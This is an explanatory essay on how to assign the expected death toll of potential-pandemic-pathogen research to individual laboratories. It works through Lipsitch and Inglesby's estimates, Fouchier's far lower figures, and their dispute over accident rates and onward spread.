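# Allocating expected catastrophic risk from research to individual laboratories

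## What does it mean to charge a laboratory with part of a catastrophe?

Some scientific research carries a small chance of a global disaster. One way to judge such research is to multiply the probability of the disaster by the harm it would do, then charge the result to the laboratory, project or year of work that creates the risk. How to do this became a practical question in a dispute over *potential pandemic pathogens*, microbes likely to be both virulent and readily transmissible in humans. The same calculation could be used to estimate how much of the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI belongs to a single company.

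The dispute began with experiments on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that often kills the people it infects but does not pass efficiently from one person to another. In 2012 two research groups published experiments that produced H5 viruses able to travel through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (Imai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2012) described a hybrid virus. It combined haemagglutinin, the surface protein that attaches the virus to a host's cells, from an H5N1 virus with seven gene segments from the H1N1 strain behind the 2009 pandemic. The haemagglutinin carried four mutations. *Airborne Transmission of Influenza A/H5N1 Virus Between Ferrets* (Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues, 2012) described introducing mutations into H5N1 and then passing the virus from ferret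 to ferret until it spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, and the virus remained sensitive to the antiviral drug oseltamivir. Herfst and colleagues concluded that H5N1 could become airborne between mammals without first mixing with another virus, and therefore posed a risk of a human pandemic.

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie summarized the dispute that followed in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017). Defenders of the experiments said virologists needed them to understand the virus and so improve surveillance and vaccines. Opponents said a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent, or that someone could misuse the results. The ferret papers prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, and a second, broader halt came in October 2014 (Akst, *Moratorium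 on Gain-of-Function Research*).

The halt began on 17 October 2014, when the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new funds for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Such work is usually called *gain-of-function* research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments. Safety incidents at federal laboratories earlier that year had prompted the pause (U.S. Government, 2014). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, at first identified 18 projects that might fall under it. Work under contract stopped, but the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants. Officials meant to have a permanent policy within a year, and they asked their advisers for methods of assessing risks and benefits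 that could apply to individual experiments or to classes of experiments. To meet that request, an adviser has to estimate how much risk one experiment or one laboratory carries.

### Expected loss

Two public health researchers who supported the pause wanted that answer in numbers. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, complained that years of qualitative argument on both sides had resolved nothing, and they took over the definition of risk that insurers use, probability times consequence. The product is the *expected loss*:

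expected loss = probability of the event × harm the event would do

The harm may be in deaths or in money. Suppose that a laboratory's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill 20 million people. The expected loss is 20,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 2,000 deaths a year. (Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate, for one laboratory working for a year on virulent and transmissible influenza, ran from 2,000 deaths to 1.4 million.)

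The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is an average over a very long run of years, or over a very large number of such laboratories. In nearly every year the laboratory would kill nobody, and in the exceptional year it would kill 20 million. The average is useful because it puts a rare disaster on the same scale as ordinary harms, and because it rises in proportion to both the probability and the harm.

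Expected loss also doesn't distinguish between a likely smaller disaster and an unlikely larger one. A 1 in 100 chance of 200,000 deaths has the same expected loss as a 1 in 10,000 chance of 20 million. Anyone who thinks a single disaster with 20 million dead is worse than a hundred disasters with 200,000 dead each can't express that view with expected loss alone. The definition also doesn't specify which harms to count. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted only deaths, and noted that a fuller account would add non-fatal illness, economic and educational losses, and damage to the credibility of science.

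### A chance per what?

A probability of 1 in 10,000 means little unless we know how much activity it covers. There are more opportunities for an accident the longer a laboratory works and the more people handle the virus, so an estimate needs a *unit of exposure*, a measured amount of the risky activity that the probability applies to.

The most common unit in the pathogen debate is the *laboratory-year*, one laboratory doing a given kind of work for one year. It is easy to count, but it ignores the laboratory's size. A *worker-year*, one person working full time for a year, corrects for this. For American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, Lipsitch and Inglesby derived a chance of at least 0.2% per laboratory-year that a worker would catch an infection from the material. From a different set of records, they derived about 1% per worker-year. At the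 second rate, a laboratory with five full-time workers would expect an infection in roughly one year out of twenty, about twenty-five times as often as the first rate implies. No simple conversion reconciles the two rates, and a reader who sees only "the annual risk" cannot tell which is meant.

A funding agency decides on projects rather than laboratories or workers. A project involving two laboratories for three years amounts to six laboratory-years. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the risk for the whole grant is about 6 in 10,000. Farquhar and colleagues would assign the risk to each project or, to save paperwork, set one figure for a whole category of similar projects.

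The project is also the better unit for a danger that depends little on time spent at the bench. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted analysts to estimate the chance that someone would use a published paper to rebuild a dangerous strain and release it. This danger comes from the decision to do the experiment and publish it, and it remains after the laboratory closes because published methods stay available for good.

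For an AI company, the nearest counterpart to an experiment is the *training run*, the long computation that produces a new model. Counting runs would suit a danger that arises during training, but would be much less suitable for one that arises from use, because people may use one model for an hour or for years.

### Why the loss falls on other people

A pandemic spreads to people in every country who had no say in the experiment that caused it. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an *externality*. Economic theory predicts that when those who decide on a risk do not bear it, they will take more of it than is good for society as a whole. If the laboratory in the example had to bear the 2,000 expected deaths itself, its managers would weigh them against the value of the research, and nobody else would need to calculate them.

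Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, though far smaller in scale than a pandemic, shows who pays in practice. The livestock virus escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright, a research site in Surrey. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent. As Farquhar and colleagues recount, governments paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and consumers paid more for food. Farquhar and colleagues call the usual arrangement a hidden subsidy. Research institutions have an implied guarantee that somebody else will cover the damage, and the money comes at unpredictable times from the budgets of agencies that had no control over the risk.

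The law ordinarily makes the party that causes a harm pay for it. For catastrophes this remedy fails even when the culprit is known, because a laboratory or university may be *judgment-proof*, meaning that the damages it may cause exceed everything it owns and so do not deter it.

A university's expected liability can be far smaller than the expected damage from its research. Suppose a university has $5 billion in assets and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $100 million a year. The university cannot pay more than its assets, so its expected liability is at most $500,000 a year, and that limit would stay the same if the damage doubled. On purely financial grounds, it would refuse to spend $1 million a year on a precaution that eliminated the risk, although the precaution would be worth a hundred times its price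 to everyone else.

Laboratories have reasons besides money to avoid a catastrophe. Scientists have consciences and reputations, and the laboratory's own workers would probably be the first to fall ill. Grant reviewers sometimes weigh such dangers as a matter of professional ethics. But these motives are uneven and do not reliably grow with the size of the disaster. Insurance does not make up for this in the worst cases, because a global pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers.

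### Absolute risk, marginal risk and shares

"The risk from this laboratory" can mean three different quantities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

*Absolute risk* is the probability that the laboratory's own work leads to catastrophe, whatever other laboratories do. *Marginal risk* is the total risk with the laboratory's work minus the total risk without it. A *share* is the part of the total risk assigned to one party under a rule that makes all the shares add up to the total.

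When laboratories do not influence one another and the probabilities are small, the three are nearly equal. They differ when one laboratory's work changes what others do. In the following illustration, laboratories A and B each have an absolute risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and B continues its work whether or not A does. All figures are chances per 10,000 per year.

| What other laboratories do | A's absolute risk | Total if A works | Total if A does not | A's marginal risk |
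|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take no notice of A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| If A stops, a less careful laboratory (risk 3) takes over its experiments | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| If A works, two less experienced laboratories (risk 2 each) imitate it | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A's own laboratory is equally dangerous in every row. But A's work makes the world safer in the second row, and in the third it adds five times A's absolute risk.

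Both kinds of reaction came up in the pathogen debate. Farquhar and colleagues worried that strict rules in a few countries would move research to countries with weaker oversight, though they thought many scientists would stay put to remain at leading laboratories. Because the ferret experiments had brought some scientists prestige, Lipsitch and Inglesby expected others around the world to take up the same work, and the danger to grow as less experienced laboratories joined in. Relocation lowers A's marginal risk and imitation raises it, but which effect is stronger cannot be determined from A's accident records.

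This makes absolute risk the most tractable of the three. It may be very hard to determine, but doing so only requires estimates of quantities such as how often workers catch infections, how likely an infection is to spread and how many people would die. Marginal risk also requires an assumption about what other parties would do if the laboratory stopped. A share must take account of the other parties too, and it requires a rule for dividing the risk that they and the laboratory create together. In the last row of the table, the marginal risks are 5 for A, 1 for B and 2 for each imitator. They add up to 10, while the total is only 6, because the imitators' 4 is counted both as their own and as part of A's. Dividing the total therefore requires a decision about who is responsible for that 4, which better accident data cannot settle.

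### What the number is for

Which quantity one needs, and how accurate it has to be, depends on the decision at hand.

Comparing projects is the least demanding use of these estimates, because the ranking stays the same if a shared error makes every estimate ten times too high. Money not spent on an experiment with a potential pandemic pathogen would usually go to other influenza research or to public health, in most cases at much lower risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore framed the funder's choice as a comparison between a portfolio that includes such experiments and one that spends the same money without them. The funder needs to ask whether the extra benefits justify the extra risk only if the first portfolio has greater benefits.

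Setting a price is harder, because a tenfold error in the risk estimate produces a tenfold error in the price. Farquhar and colleagues proposed converting the absolute risk into money and adding it to the cost of a grant. Reviewers would then weigh the scientific merits against the full cost to society, and nobody would have to predict what rival laboratories might do.

A ban requires a judgment that some work is too dangerous at any price on offer. The 2014 pause temporarily banned new funding, and Lipsitch and Inglesby did not want all of it to become permanent. They thought the risks of experiments that make bird flu more transmissible clearly outweighed the benefits, but expected that other experiments might pass an individual assessment. Current American policy is stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July,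 prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, a category that includes work to increase a microbe's transmissibility where serious consequences for society could follow. Borderline projects need a full risk-benefit assessment and a review by an independent body. Federal agencies have 180 days to issue guidance, and an earlier suspension of such funding continues until the new system is in place. The prohibition does not cover work at institutions that take no federal money, and extending it to them would require further legislation. How much it lowers the total risk therefore depends on how much of the work continues with private money or abroad.

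People usually assign blame after the event. Two equally careless laboratories have the same expected loss, even if one starts a pandemic and the other never has an accident. Only the first has victims who can ask for compensation, and they must show that a particular party was at fault, which the prosecutors after Pirbright could not do. A public body can avoid that difficulty by charging both laboratories in advance for their expected loss, because no court then has to trace the outbreak to its source.

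## How was the expected death toll of a laboratory-year calculated?

A public body that wants to charge laboratories in advance needs to know the expected death toll of one laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated this for laboratories that create virulent, transmissible influenza viruses. They called their calculation illustrative and expected official risk assessors to repeat it in more detail.

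Lipsitch and Inglesby divided an accident into stages: a worker catches the virus, the infection spreads beyond control, part of the world's population falls ill, and some of those people die. They gave each stage a number, or a low and a high number, and multiplied across the stages. The table redoes the multiplication from their inputs.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker per laboratory-year (4 ÷ 2,044) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
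| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Deaths in the pandemic** | 16.8 million | 1.6 billion |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | 1,680 | 1.9 million |

The published figures differ slightly from those in the table. The 2014 article gave a pandemic toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The two low figures were inconsistent, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, February 2015) changed the pandemic toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion and the upper expected toll to 1.6 million, but left the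 lower expected toll at 2,000. The remaining differences are due to rounding, mostly of 0.12% down to 0.1%.

### The accident rate

The 0.2% comes from American records on *select agents*, dangerous microbes and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) explain the calculation in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated each year from 2004 to 2010, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. In that time, four workers caught infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories.

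The four infections are from level 3 laboratories only, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which compiled the records, had not published separate counts. The calculated rate is therefore too low. If half of the laboratory-years were at level 3, the rate would be 0.4%. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites eleven laboratory-acquired infections from the same records, none of them fatal and none passed on to another person. Dividing all eleven by 2,044 gives a rate of about 0.5% for a mixture of containment levels.

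The 0.2% rate is also imprecise because it is based on only four infections. If infections occur at random at a steady rate, four of them are compatible with a true rate of about 0.05% to 0.5% (a 95% confidence interval). Lipsitch and Inglesby used 0.2% for both the low and high ends of their range, so the range does not reflect this uncertainty.

None of the infections involved a virus either, as Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), their response to the virologist Ron Fouchier, who had put the risk far lower. They knew of no evidence that level 3 laboratories working on bacteria have more accidents than those working on viruses, and they pointed to infections in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain. There is little direct evidence on influenza. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza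 A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among workers exposed to an old pandemic strain, but the researchers tested few people and called the risk of laboratory-acquired influenza unknown.

Official counts probably miss some infections. Many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood, and such tests have sometimes revealed past infections that nobody had connected with an accident. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes such cases, but adds that these infections were likely mild or symptomless and, if so, posed little risk of spread. Counting them would raise the accident rate but should also lower the average chance that an infection spreads.

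More recent records are also not enough to determine the rate. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69.3% of them caused by procedural errors. Converting such a count into a rate requires the number of laboratory-years it covers. Merler and colleagues could say only that the world had several thousand level 3 laboratories, because no official total existed.

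Klotz and Sylvester had earlier estimated the risk of a release at 0.3% per laboratory per year, a figure Merler and colleagues cite from a 2012 article. This is close to the 0.2% from the select agent records. Estimates for one planned building differed far more. The Department of Homeland Security first estimated a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape from a facility in Kansas during its fifty-year life, or about 2.4% a year. It later reduced the estimate to 0.11% for the whole fifty years, which makes the annual risk roughly a thousand times lower. A National Research Council committee objected that the new figure relied on overly optimistic estimates of human error. Klotz and Sylvester agreed with the committee and used 2.4% as their worst case.

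### From one infected worker to a pandemic

Most chains of infection die out by chance or because health authorities stop them. The range of 5 to 60% for the chance that a chain does not die out comes from what *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) calls simple *branching process* models. In these models, each infected person infects a random number of others, each of whom does the same, and the modeller calculates how often the chain continues indefinitely.

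The chance that a chain of infections starting with one worker keeps going depends on how unevenly people spread the infection, as well as on the average number each person infects. Suppose the average is 1.5. If three-quarters of infected people infect two others each and the rest infect nobody, the chain keeps going about 67% of the time. If one in ten infects fifteen others and the rest infect nobody, it keeps going only about 6% of the time, because nine times in ten the first worker infects nobody.

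Merler and colleagues built a much more detailed simulation. They used census data to construct an artificial population of the Netherlands, with households, schools and workplaces, and infected one worker in a laboratory in Rotterdam. They ran the epidemic 1,000 times for each set of assumptions, varying the *basic reproduction number* from 1.1 to 2.5. This is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes, and it was roughly 1.3 to 2 in past influenza pandemics. They counted an escape as contained if the disease disappeared within five months and caused fewer than 1,000 cases.

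When nobody intervened, the chance of an outbreak rose from about 25% at a reproduction number of 1.1 to more than 80% above 2. The researchers then added a response that took effect three days after the first warning, in which authorities closed the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced contacts, and shut 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. This cut the chance of an outbreak to less than 10% for reproduction numbers below 1.5. Containment was much less likely for a virus as transmissible as the 1918 influenza, with a reproduction number of 1.8 or more.

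In many of the failures with a reproduction number below 1.5, nobody noticed the escape because the worker and close contacts showed no recognizable illness while the virus passed to strangers. For reproduction numbers above 1.5, the chance of an unnoticed escape was as high as 5% if tracers could identify 60% of infected close contacts, and 15% if they could identify 40%. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, treats 5 to 15% as the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, but that range leaves out the outbreaks that authorities detect and fail to stop. Lipsitch and Inglesby summarized the simulation as a 10 to 20% chance that an infection would escape control, which is well inside their range of 5 to 60%.

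Merler and colleagues modelled the response partly on a 2003 case in Singapore, in which a worker caught SARS in a laboratory. Officials traced 84 contacts, quarantined 25 of them and found no further infections. Influenza is harder to contain because its incubation period is one or two days, compared with up to ten for SARS, and people without symptoms may cause up to half of all infections.

The simulation also suggests that laboratories doing identical work should carry different charges depending on their location. When the reproduction number was below 1.5, a hypothetical laboratory in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to cause an outbreak than one in London. A single figure per laboratory-year averages over such differences.

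Merler and colleagues considered only whether an outbreak would be contained locally. Lipsitch and Inglesby needed the probability of a global pandemic, so they assumed that any uncontrolled outbreak would become one, reasoning that nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible influenza virus once it was widespread.

### How many people would die

The share of people infected, 24 to 38%, comes from past influenza pandemics. It is the best-supported of the uncertain inputs and contributes least to the width of the final range.

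The share of infected people who die contributes most to the range of the estimate. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu have died, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used this as their worst case. They assumed a greatly weakened virus that killed 1% for the low end. They had no data on how deadly a transmissible strain would be in humans, because nobody had ever caught one.

The 38% and the 60% also count different things. The 38% is a share of everyone and includes people with mild infections, while the 60% is a share of known cases. Multiplying them makes sense only if few human H5N1 infections have gone unnoticed. In their reply to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby said that the question was not settled, but they saw little evidence of large numbers of missed mild cases.

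### Charging the worker instead of the laboratory

Lipsitch and Inglesby repeated the calculation with a second set of accident records, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH. Workers in its level 3 laboratories had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 317 years of full-time work, which gives an infection rate of about 1% per worker-year.

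With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of a pandemic becomes 0.05 to 0.6% per worker-year, and the expected toll becomes about 8,400 to 9.6 million deaths. (The 2014 article gives the rounded range "between 10,000 and over 10 million".) One full-time worker therefore accounts for about five times the expected toll that the first calculation gives for a whole laboratory. The five-worker laboratory in the earlier example would have an expected toll of 42,000 to 48 million deaths a year.

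Part of the gap may arise because the two data sets measure laboratory time differently. A registered laboratory adds a full laboratory-year to the first data set even if its staff spend only a few weeks working with dangerous microbes. The second counts hours worked in level 3 laboratories, and Lipsitch and Inglesby later defended it as the more relevant measure for that reason. But it covers a single institute, its earliest records date from 1982, and it includes only three infections.

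A risk that looks negligible for one laboratory may be large for a whole field of research. Klotz and Sylvester imagined ten laboratories working for ten years, each with a 0.2% chance per year of a worker catching an infection. The chance of at least one infection is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year, ten years of work by 14 laboratories would carry a chance of about 1.4 to 13% of starting a pandemic.

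### Reasons the result may be too high or too low

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed several reasons why they might have overstated the risk. Most experiments of this kind take place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires. Vaccines and antiviral drugs might protect workers and slow the spread. Researchers might engineer a strain that can infect the animals in the experiment but spreads less easily among people. The virus might kill fewer than 1% of those infected, and a virus that passes between ferrets may not pass between humans.

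The last two reasons affect how to interpret the lower figure of 2,000. If the virus killed 0.1% of those infected, the low end would fall to about 170 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The calculation also in effect treats every experiment as producing a virus that spreads among humans. If only one experiment in ten did, both ends of the range would fall by a factor of ten.

On the other hand, the accident rate is too low because its denominator is too large. The accident data also come only from American laboratories, but researchers may take up this work in some countries with weaker standards. The calculation counts only deaths and no other losses. Lipsitch and Inglesby do not quantify any of these corrections, so a reader cannot tell whether they would raise or lower the result overall.

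### How to read the range

The corrected range, from 2,000 to 1.6 million, spans a factor of 800. It is this wide because the share who die varies by a factor of 60, the chance of worldwide spread by a factor of 12, and the share infected by a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 1,140, which rounding reduced to 800. Knowing how deadly the virus is would narrow the range a great deal, but better accident records would hardly narrow it, since the calculation uses a single number for the accident rate.

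Multiplying all the low inputs gives the lower bound, and multiplying all the high ones gives the upper bound, but neither shows how likely the values in between are. If each of the three uncertain inputs independently had a 1 in 10 chance of being at or near its high end, the chance of all three being there at once, which the highest results require, would be 1 in 1,000. That chance would be greater if the inputs tended to be high together, though Merler and colleagues noted that a pathogen's deadliness often has no obvious relation to its transmissibility.

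The middle of the range is not a best estimate either. The midpoint between 2,000 and 1.6 million is about 800,000, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 57,000. Klotz instead chose intermediate inputs: a 10% chance of worldwide spread, 20% of people infected and 10% of those dying. With an accident rate of 0.2%, these give 28,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. But his figure of 20% infected is below the historical range, and other intermediate values could be just as reasonable.

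A true expected toll requires a probability for each possible value of each input, and unlikely high values can raise the average a lot. If someone is 90% confident that the virus would kill 1% of those infected and gives a 10% chance that it would kill 60%, the average fatality rate is 6.9%. With every other input at its low end, this raises the expected toll from 1,680 deaths to about 11,600.

A funder can still use the bounds without such probabilities. If an experiment's benefits would not justify even 2,000 expected deaths a year, the funder can refuse it without knowing where in the range the true figure lies, provided the low inputs are low enough. But a body setting a charge has to choose one figure, and the range alone gives it no reason to prefer 2,000 to a figure 800 times as high. In Scientific American's *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*, Lipsitch himself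 called the estimate of 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year preliminary and the chances of such an event hard to estimate.

The calculation also counts only escapes that begin with the accidental infection of a worker. It leaves out escapes through faulty drains, like the one at Pirbright, and deliberate misuse, whether by rebuilding a published strain or by theft from a laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought theft unlikely at most laboratories but noted that scientists had previously used pathogens from their own laboratories to do harm.

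## Why did two calculations for the same kind of experiment differ by a factor of two billion?

In January 2015 Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had carried out one of the 2012 ferret experiments, published his own estimate of the risk in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that Lipsitch and Inglesby had relied on accident records from other laboratories and ignored the precautions at his. After allowing for those precautions, he put the chance that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on at between 0.25 and 3 in a trillion per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby had put the chance of a pandemic at 0.05 to 0.6% per worker-year. Each end of their range is 2 billion times as high as the matching end of his.

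### Fouchier's calculation

Fouchier began with the American select agent records for 2004 to 2010, but he counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had permission to work with select agents, which makes 70,000 person-years. None of them had a recorded viral infection, so he took the rate of viral infection to be less than 1 per 70,000 person-years.

Fouchier then reduced this rate three times, to account for the Rotterdam laboratory's extra precautions, vaccination, and prompt treatment with oseltamivir. Ordinary level 3 laboratories use cabinets with an open front, but workers in Rotterdam reach the virus only through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, which are kept at low pressure so that air flows inward if a box leaks. The workers also wear masks, train extensively and handle animals in pairs. Fouchier had no figure for the effect of these precautions and assumed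 that together they cut the risk at least tenfold. He used published effectiveness figures of 65% for vaccination and 80% for oseltamivir.

1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 1 in 10 million per person-year

Ten people had access to the facility, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

He also thought the chance that an infected worker would start an epidemic was far lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5 to 60%. He divided their range by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus. He divided it by another 100 because a quarantined worker would be in contact with at most one person, a partner, instead of the roughly 100 people an adult ordinarily meets in five days. He then halved it because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to humans. This left a chance of 2.5 to 30 in a million that an infection would spread.

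Fouchier multiplied the two parts to get his final range. For ten workers, the upper end is one such event in 33 billion years, and he noted that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. He called the risk negligible and concluded that the research could restart wherever laboratories took comparable precautions.

A waiting time of 33 billion years means a chance of 1 in 33 billion each year. Even with Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case of 1.6 billion deaths, the expected toll is only about 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier considered such death tolls unrealistic but did not propose an alternative figure, so the factor of 2 billion compares only the probabilities. If his probabilities were right, there would be almost nothing to charge his laboratory for, however deadly the virus.

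### Where the two billion comes from

The table breaks down the gap by step, showing the factor by which each step makes Fouchier's figure lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| Accident record: 4 infections in 70,000 person-years instead of 1% per worker-year | 175 |
| Leaving out the bacterial infections: fewer than 1 instead of 4 | 4 |
| Equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
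| Vaccination | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 |
| **Chance of infection, all steps** | **about 100,000** |
| Less virus given off by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Adaptation to ferrets | 2 |
| **Chance of onward spread, all steps** | **20,000** |
| **Total** | **about 2 billion** |

Much of the difference in infection rates comes from the choice of accident record and the exclusion of bacteria, which together account for a factor of 700. Fouchier's three precautions in Rotterdam account for a factor of about 140. The 1% rate is based on hours actually worked, whereas Fouchier counts a person-year for each year someone has permission to work with select agents, however seldom they do so. If people with permission spent a tenth of their working time in the laboratory on average, his starting rate per hour worked would be ten times as high.

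The gap also depends on the unit. Lipsitch and Inglesby's other infection rate, 0.2% per laboratory-year, is 2,000 times Fouchier's rate for a laboratory with ten workers. Multiplying that by the same factor of 20,000 for onward spread gives a difference of 40 million times per laboratory-year, instead of 2 billion times per worker-year.

### The reply

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied to Fouchier in the same journal. They first argued that observing no viral infections does not show that the rate is zero, or even very low. When no events are observed, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the amount of exposure. For 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, the limit is 0.15% per laboratory-year, not far below the 0.2% they had used. The limit for viruses alone should be higher, because many of those laboratory-years involved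 no viruses.

They called the tenfold reduction for equipment and training arbitrary. They agreed that Fouchier's precautions deserved some credit, but wanted impartial risk assessors to decide how much. They also said that adjusting for vaccines and drugs partly counted the same protection twice. Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines or prompt treatment against the microbes they handled, so the recorded infections already reflected some of that protection. The size of the double count depends on how many workers were protected, and how well.

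A laboratory also cannot be sure of such protection before it does the experiment. Some ferret experiments used types of bird flu that had no licensed vaccine, and a vaccine or drug that works against the original strain may fail against the altered one. A funder has to set the charge before anyone can test whether it does.

Precautions at the home laboratory also do little if the virus leaves it by mistake. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff removed material from high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. In one case the material contained anthrax bacteria, in another it may have contained Ebola virus, and in the third it was a sample of a milder influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. People who receive such material may not have the equipment or vaccinations that staff at the sending laboratory have.

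Lipsitch and Inglesby objected most strongly to the reductions in onward spread. They estimated from clinical data that oseltamivir reduces an infected person's infectiousness by a factor of about 5. Their best guess for vaccination, based on weaker evidence, was a factor of 1.7. Together, the drug and vaccine might reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also found no data to support the further factor of 100 for quarantine.

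Treatment and quarantine also work only if someone notices the exposure in time. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed until it has spread, these measures cannot reduce the average risk more than tenfold, even if they work perfectly in the other nine cases. Fouchier's combined factor of 10,000 therefore requires that no more than about 1 in 10,000 infections go unnoticed, unless vaccination accounts for most of the reduction. Merler and colleagues had used a simulation to estimate the chance of an undetected escape at around 5 to 15%.

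The factor of 2 for adaptation to ferrets is small, but it also weakens the case for the experiments. Researchers had justified them by arguing that spread between ferrets helps to predict spread between humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the strains made this way were dangerous to people. The risk would then fall by a factor of four, but health officials who watched for the same mutations in nature would be tracking harmless strains three times out of four. A laboratory that claims a lower risk because its virus may not infect humans should therefore also claim less benefit from the work.

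They made a similar point about deadliness. Fouchier had noted that none of the ferrets infected through the air died, but there were only six, and zero deaths out of six is compatible with a true death rate of up to 46%.

Their last argument, which applies to any very small probability, is that the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be much larger than the probability it gives. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the true risk is 0.05% per worker-year, the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 2 million per worker-year, which is 2 million times Fouchier's lower figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so adding precautions to the calculation would hardly change the result.

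The reply seriously weakens Fouchier's largest factors, but it does not establish the 1% infection rate, which rests on three infections at one institute. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's own figures, an assessor sympathetic to Fouchier might grant the full factor of 10 for equipment and training and a factor of 8 for drugs and vaccine. This would lower the chance of a pandemic from 0.05–0.6% to about 0.0006–0.0075% per worker-year. For ten workers, that is 0.006–0.075% per laboratory-year, only slightly below the 0.01–0.1% that Lipsitch and Inglesby derived from the records of whole laboratories.

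### Klotz's objection and Fouchier's answer

Klotz accepted, for the sake of argument, that a laboratory like Fouchier's would have one infection in a million years, but he objected to judging the risk by a single laboratory. If 30 laboratories worked for ten years at that rate, the chance of at least one infection would be 0.03%. If an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. Klotz remarked that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project with such a toll.

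The number of laboratories affects the total expected deaths but barely changes the number attributed to each laboratory. A single laboratory working for one year would also be expected to cause 14 deaths, because 0.000001 × 0.1 × 140 million = 14. Klotz reached this figure by accepting Fouchier's infection rate but rejecting his estimate of onward spread. If the chance of onward spread is 3 in 100,000, the upper end of Fouchier's range, the expected number falls to about 0.004 deaths per laboratory-year.

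In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) complained that Klotz had given no reason for using 10%. He said that little more than a handful of laboratories had worked on airborne transmission of bird flu, all with rigorous precautions, and that a toll of 140 million was inconsistent with past influenza pandemics. He added that the CDC incidents had not infected anyone.

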